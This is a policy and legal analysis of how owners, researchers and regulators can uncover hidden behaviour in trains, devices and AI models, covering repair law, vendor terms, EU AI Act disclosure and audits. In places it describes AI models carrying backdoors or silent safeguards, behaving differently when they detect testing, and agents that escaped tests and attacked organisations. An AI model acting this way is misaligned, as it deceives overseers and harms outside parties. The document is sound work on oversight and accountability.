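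Woźniak answers that train operators regarded a train as broken if it would not move and as repaired once it moved again. He also asks how the group could have identified an error when its analysis indicated that somebody had installed the lock on purpose. The Court's definition helps the group here. It depends on whether the program malfunctions, not on what the programmer intended, so it seems to cover a lock that stops a sound train.

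In October 2024, the Court held that Sony could not use the software directive to ban a product that only changed variables held temporarily in a PlayStation's memory, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice interprets EU rules on legal protection of software*. The same reasoning might protect the changes to the trains' stored settings, although those settings remain when the power is off. But it would not excuse the decompiling. It could even help Newag, because if changing a variable leaves the program untouched, Newag can argue that nobody corrected the program.

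The train that locks itself every November and December is the hardest case. The group found the date rule by decompiling the software but left it in place. If the law protects decompiling only when a correction follows, an owner could not know whether an investigation was legal until it was over. A court could avoid this problem by treating diagnosis as a necessary part of correction, but the Top System ruling concerned an agency that had disabled a function.

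The ban on other uses may cause the group more trouble, since its members described their findings in public talks. Neither of the Court's two answers covers publishing an account of what decompiled code does. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, told Woźniak that the suit might be strategic, meant to discourage public debate. Krechetov and Savenkova reported that in July 2024 SPS was preparing a counterclaim seeking an apology and damages for the trains' downtime.

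### The American ban on bypassing locks

In the US, owners also face Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technical lock, such as firmware encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban can apply even to someone who owns the device and only wants to fix it.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) lists exemptions for diagnosing, maintaining and repairing vehicles, medical devices and "devices primarily designed for use by consumers". The current exemptions, published in the Federal Register (2024), also cover good-faith security research. Researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, be looking for a security flaw, and work in a way designed to avoid harm.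 NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also notes a new 2024 exemption for repairing commercial food equipment used in shops.

These exemptions allow people to bypass a lock but not to sell others a tool for doing so. They also do not override contracts. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering. A European vendor, however, cannot use a contract to rule out error correction completely.

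The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, which must go through the full procedure again (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The first comments are due on 7 December and the last on 22 March 2027.

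Medical device makers had lost in court eight weeks before that announcement. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that a federal appeals court treated using copyrighted software to repair medical devices as fair use, which needs no permission. But the manufacturers then gave the Copyright Office new evidence. Their trade association, AdvaMed, argued that the software for servicing a device is a separate work from the software that runs it, with its own lock, and that makers sell access to it separately, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter.

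Makers of other products could use the same argument. An owner might then be allowed to open the program that runs a machine, but not the diagnostic program used to find out why it has stopped. The repair company Trimedx told the Office that, because of such locks, it had to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and leaving a device out of use.

The Office grouped 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, together with the medical one, into ten classes. One would let owners of smart televisions remove software that recognises what they are watching.

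### Why AI researchers did not get an exemption

In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office considered an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, such as whether their answers are biased. NTIA supported the exemption, but the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress refused it.

Perlmutter accepted that the research was important, but Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the finding that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. An exemption from the ban on bypassing locks will not restore a researcher's account if a vendor closes it. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the request "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in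 Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Some supporters of the research welcomed the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the Office clarified that common techniques for testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201. That removes one legal threat, though the Office's view does not bind a court. The reasoning also would not cover a researcher who broke encryption to reach a model's weights. It is unclear whether any of the ten classes for 2027 revives the request.

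### What vendors' terms allow

A person who tests a hosted model has usually agreed to the vendor's terms. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms prohibited reverse engineering, extracting output automatically, and bypassing rate limits or safety measures. They allowed reverse engineering only where the law does not permit a ban on it. Anthropic's consumer terms at the time also banned reverse engineering, and allowed access by script only through an API key or with the company's permission. Both companies prohibited using the service to develop competing models. Vendors revise such terms often, so a tester should save the version in force on the day of the test.

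These terms did not ban a customer from asking questions and comparing the answers. But a careful comparison needs hundreds of answers, which few people will collect by hand.

Some software contracts also restrict the publication of test results. Oracle's licences became known for this after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering measurements of its database in the 1980s. Amazon's and Google's cloud terms let customers publish benchmarks if they include enough detail for others to repeat them. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing assessments of a product, but it does not require vendors to allow the testing behind those assessments.

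Breaking a vendor's terms is not automatically a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create false accounts to test job websites for discrimination. A US federal court held that breaching the sites' terms would not by itself violate the main federal law against hacking. The vendor can still close the account without going to court.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer two. The legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting problems. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers against account suspension, either by having independent bodies such as universities approve them in advance or by giving them a fair appeal if they are suspended.

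The second promise matters because suspension is the more likely penalty. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the film artist Reid Southen's accounts after he posted images generated with it that closely resembled scenes from well-known films.

Several AI companies already had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as finding ways to break into their servers. Longpre and colleagues found that these mostly did not cover research into how a model behaves. After seeing an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI extended its policy to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere allowed customers to stress-test its API and attack its models, but made no explicit legal promise.

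Vendors reasonably worry that people who misuse a model will call themselves researchers once caught. A request for instructions to make a weapon looks the same whoever sends it, and an attacker who cannot be suspended can keep probing a safeguard until it fails. Advance approval would address much of this worry, since an attacker would have to get past the university first. But it would also exclude most ordinary customers, and someone would have to pay for the reviews. Some companies instead kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which makes the promise least dependable when a finding embarrasses them.

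A safe harbour for vulnerabilities is also poorly suited to hidden vendor behaviour. It encourages researchers to report flaws that the company wants to know about. A company that installed a behaviour on purpose would learn nothing new from a private report, and a rule against publishing without its consent would help it keep the behaviour secret.

### A robot that stops working offline

Suppose a household robot stops whenever the internet connection fails, and its owner wants to know why. In the EU or the United States, the owner can begin by disconnecting the router and recording which servers the robot tries to reach. Neither step requires decompiling software or breaking a digital lock.

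If the traffic does not explain why the robot stopped, an owner in the EU should check what the maker promised. If the maker stated in the manual that the robot needs a connection, it is working as described and there is probably no error to correct. If the maker advertised offline use, the stop looks like a malfunction. The owner may then decompile the relevant part and disable the check, unless the contract reserves such repairs for the maker. If the maker has agreed to supply a fix, the owner should ask for it first.

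An American owner could rely on the exemption for consumer devices to bypass a lock on the firmware if this is necessary for diagnosis or repair. The rule defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. Finding out why the robot stops counts as diagnosis, whatever the answer is. Making it run offline is harder to justify if it never did so before. Even if it once did and an update removed the ability, the maker could argue that the update was an authorised change. The owner should also check whether the firmware's licence bans reverse engineering, because the exemption would not override such a ban.

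### A subscriber who suspects weaker answers

Suppose a subscriber suspects that a chatbot gives worse answers about one subject. The Top System ruling could at most cover the app on the subscriber's phone, and only if the app were malfunctioning. Section 1201 is unlikely to prevent the subscriber from testing the chatbot with ordinary questions, since doing so does not bypass a lock.

The subscriber could type pairs of questions into the app and save the answers with little risk of breaching the terms. Twenty pairs might reveal a consistent refusal but not a slight decline in quality. A script that operates the app could collect enough answers to detect such a decline, but would probably breach the terms. The terms would usually allow the subscriber to send the questions through the API, provided the answers were not used to build a competing model. This would test the app's behaviour only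 if the app and the API used the same model, system prompt and classifiers.

Trying to extract the system prompt or get past a classifier would be riskier, because the vendor could treat it as an attack on its safeguards. If the vendor closed the account partway through, the subscriber would be unable to repeat the test. Several people with separate accounts could reduce that risk by splitting the questions, which also keeps each person's use closer to normal.

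## What could regulators require vendors to disclose, and how could they check it?

A customer investigating a vendor has to work within the contract and can lose the account at any time. A regulator with legal powers can order the vendor to hand over documents, model weights and access to its servers, and can punish it for lying. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026.

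### What the EU AI Act makes vendors write down

The European Commission's *Article 53*, its official copy of that part of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, sets out four duties for the providers of these models. They must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
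- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Other providers can skip the first two duties if they release the weights under a free and open licence.

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice says a vendor should give business customers the information meant for them without being asked. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gets its information only on request. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of what regulators can request, which includes the main design choices in training. A vendor that had trained a trigger into a model would therefore have to mention it there or file an incomplete document.

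The code of practice is voluntary, but vendors can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before releasing it (BCLP, *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*). *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) lists what this report must contain about the model's intended behaviour: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

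Another duty in the Act comes closer to a declaration of triggers, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Makers must tell the organisations that use these systems about known circumstances that may affect accuracy. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

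### Does any of this cover a silent safeguard?

Fable 5's original safeguard weakened some answers without notifying the users who asked. None of the duties on general-purpose models clearly required Anthropic to notify them.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that business customers must receive, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the formats it accepts. It has no entry for behaviour that depends on the request. But Article 53 requires vendors to explain a model's limitations, and a company that had built a tool for machine-learning engineers could argue that the safeguard was one. Anthropic could answer that its system card had explained the safeguard. The duty does not extend to individual subscribers.

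The report to the AI Office might not have covered the safeguard either. Fable 5 did not refuse the flagged requests, so a list of refusal topics could be complete without them. If Anthropic weakened an answer by steering the model's internal activity, the system prompt would not show it. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), however, a risk assessment should cover the system architecture and other software around the model. That gives the AI Office a reason to ask about classifiers, but the engineer who received the weakened answer would still not know it had been weakened.

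### What the Commission can do now

Before August, EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* pointed this out when OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models. Anthropic was under pressure at the time to provide access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

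Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can now evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access it may demand, which can include the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and permission to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can also make the vendor switch off any logging that would track its tests.

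The European Commission can then ask a vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under *Article 93*. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a vendor for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as well as for breaking the other rules. A vendor that may be free to hide a safeguard from its users therefore still risks a large fine if it denies the safeguard's existence to the Commission.

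The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before the powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests, not hidden behaviour in a product. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open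 in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says in Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that stage. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

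In a statement to Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission took the broader position that the duty to reduce systemic risks begins with a model's large pretraining run and lasts until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and depends on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should update the Act.

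A backdoor might raise this question, because the best evidence of who installed it would be in training records from before the release. The documentation duty reduces this problem, because it covers the training of any model that has since reached the market. A silent safeguard in a released product would not raise the question, because the product is already on the market.

### What US law requires

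The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including important omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer. A customer who read Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 could reasonably have concluded that the model had no silent safeguard, and a passage in a very long system card may not be enough to correct that impression. Anthropic could reply that a safeguard affecting about 0.03% of requests made no difference to most buyers. It is unclear whether any court or regulator has considered either argument.

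Consumer law usually works after the damage is done. The states' settlement with Apple also covers future updates, but it binds only Apple. According to news reports that Bot Mutiny summarises, the FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and in October it demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The summaries do not mention silent safeguards.

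California's frontier model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a slightly worse answer about chip design falls well outside its focus. It also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule if it published a reassuring safety score knowing that its model had recognised the test and behaved differently. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

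Federal purchasing rules address hidden behaviour more directly, but only for partisan or ideological judgements. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to avoid language models whose developers intentionally built in such judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Grok's instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation is the sort of judgement the order describes. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, and the order discourages officials from demanding model weights. An agency cannot tell from those documents alone whether they are complete.

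### Do restrictions by country find hidden behaviour?

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restricting AI models by country of origin. They consider American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights a security risk, and want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples of companies that use them.

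This kind of rule replaces the search for hidden behaviour with an assumption about which vendors are likely to hide something. In Booz Allen's tests, one Chinese model wrote much less secure code for a US agency and another showed no change, so country of origin was a poor guide to the individual model. The rule would also have missed Fable 5's silent safeguard, because Anthropic is American.

Origin is better evidence of which government can give a vendor orders. That matters for a connected bus or a hosted service, but much less for downloaded weights that an American company runs on its own servers. A company that replaces such a model with a hosted American one also loses white-box access to the model it runs.

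The chairs' proposal still has a reasonable defence. No existing scan can show that a model is free of backdoors, so a power grid operator may sensibly take the precaution of refusing a supplier it distrusts. But the operator would still need to test the American model it used instead.

### A declaration for AI products

Car makers must already declare their auxiliary emission control devices to US regulators. Ferrara argues that applying the term "defeat device" to AI would bring in an established enforcement system, including strict liability (penalties without proof of intent) and checks on products after sale.

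An equivalent declaration for AI could have six entries. The table shows them for Fable 5's original safeguard, based on what Anthropic published at launch and in the following days.

| Entry | What Anthropic published | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Requests about frontier model development, such as pretraining pipelines and chip design | The classifier's rules and how often it flags harmless requests |
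| Effect | Fable 5 answers less usefully, through a changed prompt, steering or fine-tuning | Which method applies when, and test scores with the safeguard on and off |
| Notice to the user | None | Nothing more |
| Share of traffic | About 0.03%, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | The counts behind the estimate |
| Reason | Concern about speeding up other developers; silence made probing harder and the release quicker | An assessment of the effect on competitors |
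| Who can change it | Not stated | The staff responsible and a record of every change |

Anthropic published much of this voluntarily, so the form would probably not be a heavy burden. The test scores are the most valuable missing item. An examiner with access to both versions could check a fairly large declared effect by comparing a few hundred answers from each, without having to guess the trigger.

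A model's responses vary with the request in too many ways to list, so regulators could limit the disclosure duty to mechanisms that the vendor built in or knows about, that weaken or slant answers, and that users aren't told about at the time. A vendor that notified users at the time would not have to file a disclosure. The duty would cover known differences that training produced, such as a model cheating far less when told it is being tested than in ordinary work. Because vendors can change a hosted model overnight, they would have to file before switching a mechanism on, perhaps with a few days' grace in an emergency.

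Some vendors would leave things out of their declarations. Volkswagen did so on purpose, and according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required about an incident in May 2026. But a declaration duty would make the omission itself an offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that slightly worse answers had harmed anyone.

### Would confidential filing solve the probing problem?

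Vendors can object that a declaration shows attackers what to probe. Regulators could respond by publishing a short version and keeping the rest confidential. The EU's AI Act already protects the confidentiality of documentation that vendors give to regulators. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

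Knowing that a safeguard exists helps an attacker much less than being notified after each attempt, and Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguard in a public document. The public version of the disclosure could therefore state the safeguard's subject, its effect and the rough share of traffic it affects without helping attackers much, while the classifier's rules stayed confidential.

However, a confidential filing informs only the regulator, so the owner would still not know which answers the safeguard had weakened. The filings would also put the details of every vendor's safeguards in one place, which would attract spies. A small regulatory office might never read most of the filings, and vendors could present an unread filing as if it were official approval.

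A delayed notice might help the owner without helping attackers much. The vendor could tell each customer after 30 days which of their requests the safeguard had affected. An attacker who improves a prompt step by step would then have to wait a month between steps. A researcher could still lose a month's work, but would know which results to discard before publishing them. An attacker with many accounts could try many prompts at once and learn something from each monthly batch, so vendors would need to test the delay before relying on it.

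### Surprise tests under ordinary use

A regulator can look for undeclared behaviour by using the product as a customer would. Ferrara proposes a protocol for such tests that keeps the task the same and varies one kind of clue at a time:

- the wording or format of the request
- technical data that comes with it
- who the user appears to be
- how closely the requests resemble a known benchmark
- signs that somebody is monitoring the model

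If answers change a lot with one kind of clue and hardly at all with the others, the examiner knows where to look for the trigger. The protocol needs only ordinary API access, but it would miss a trigger based on a kind of clue it doesn't test. Ferrara presents it as a research proposal, without test results.

The Commission can't easily surprise a vendor with a formal evaluation, because its request for access has to state the purpose and set a deadline. Without logs the vendor can't see the evaluators' questions, but it could still connect them to a system with fewer hidden behaviours than the one its customers use. The AI Office could check for this by also buying ordinary subscriptions under other names and comparing the answers.

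### Access to logs and to the whole system

Examiners can use logs to confirm parts of a declaration that they can't confirm from the product's answers. If a vendor declares that a safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, an examiner who draws 100,000 requests at random from the classifier's log should find about 30 that were flagged. A count of 30 would put the true share between about 0.02% and 0.04%. The examiner could then read only those 30 requests to see how many were harmless.

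The examiner needs to see how the parts of a product work together. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most audits study either the model alone or the finished application from outside. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. Studying the language model alone would not explain why the report was made. Neumann and Singh suggest directions for research but no finished audit method.

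Their argument also exposes a weakness in EU law. Its duties for general-purpose AI apply to models, but Fable 5's safeguard began with a classifier, which a vendor could describe as separate from the model. The Commission can reduce this problem by using its right to inspect hosting servers and internal systems.

### Who should do the audits?

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Its implementing regulation requires it to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Vendors can object to an expert who does not meet the criteria. These rules protect the evaluation's credibility, but they probably exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

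METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for AI developers, also includes independent external assessors. An expert appointed by the regulator is more convincing, because a developer that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

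### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

An employee may know about a hidden behaviour that no outside test would find. California's regulator, for example, got its first honest explanation of Volkswagen's cars from an employee who disobeyed instructions.

California's SB 53 protects employees at frontier developers from retaliation if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer who reported that a model was quietly giving competitors worse answers might have no protection under SB 53. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations, so it would protect that engineer only if the behaviour seemed to break the Act. A duty to declare silent safeguards would widen the protection in both places, because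 failing to declare one would then be a violation that employees could report.

Neither law pays whistleblowers. US car safety law does, and in 2021 the regulator awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee. The False Claims Act also gives people who expose fraud against the federal government a share of the money recovered. If a vendor lied in a declaration that was part of a federal contract, one of its engineers might be able to claim under that Act. Rewards can encourage weak accusations or leaks of trade secrets. Paying only when a penalty follows discourages weak accusations, and a secure channel to the regulator reduces the need to leak.

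### How large should penalties be?

A fine deters a vendor only if the vendor expects regulators to find out. With a maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover and a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 0.15% of turnover. A hidden behaviour that earned more than that would still be profitable, leaving aside the damage to the vendor's reputation. Better detection and rewards for insiders who report violations may therefore deter vendors more than a higher maximum fine would.

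The threat of losing a market can work faster, as it did when regulators warned Volkswagen that they might not certify its next models. The Commission has a comparable power. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restrictions are among the strongest tools in the AI Act, but he warned that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model.

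A ban also harms customers who did nothing wrong, as the sudden suspension of Fable 5 did in June. To limit that harm, a regulator could first order the vendor to switch off the undeclared mechanism and let an outside expert verify the change. It could then ban the model only if the vendor refused.
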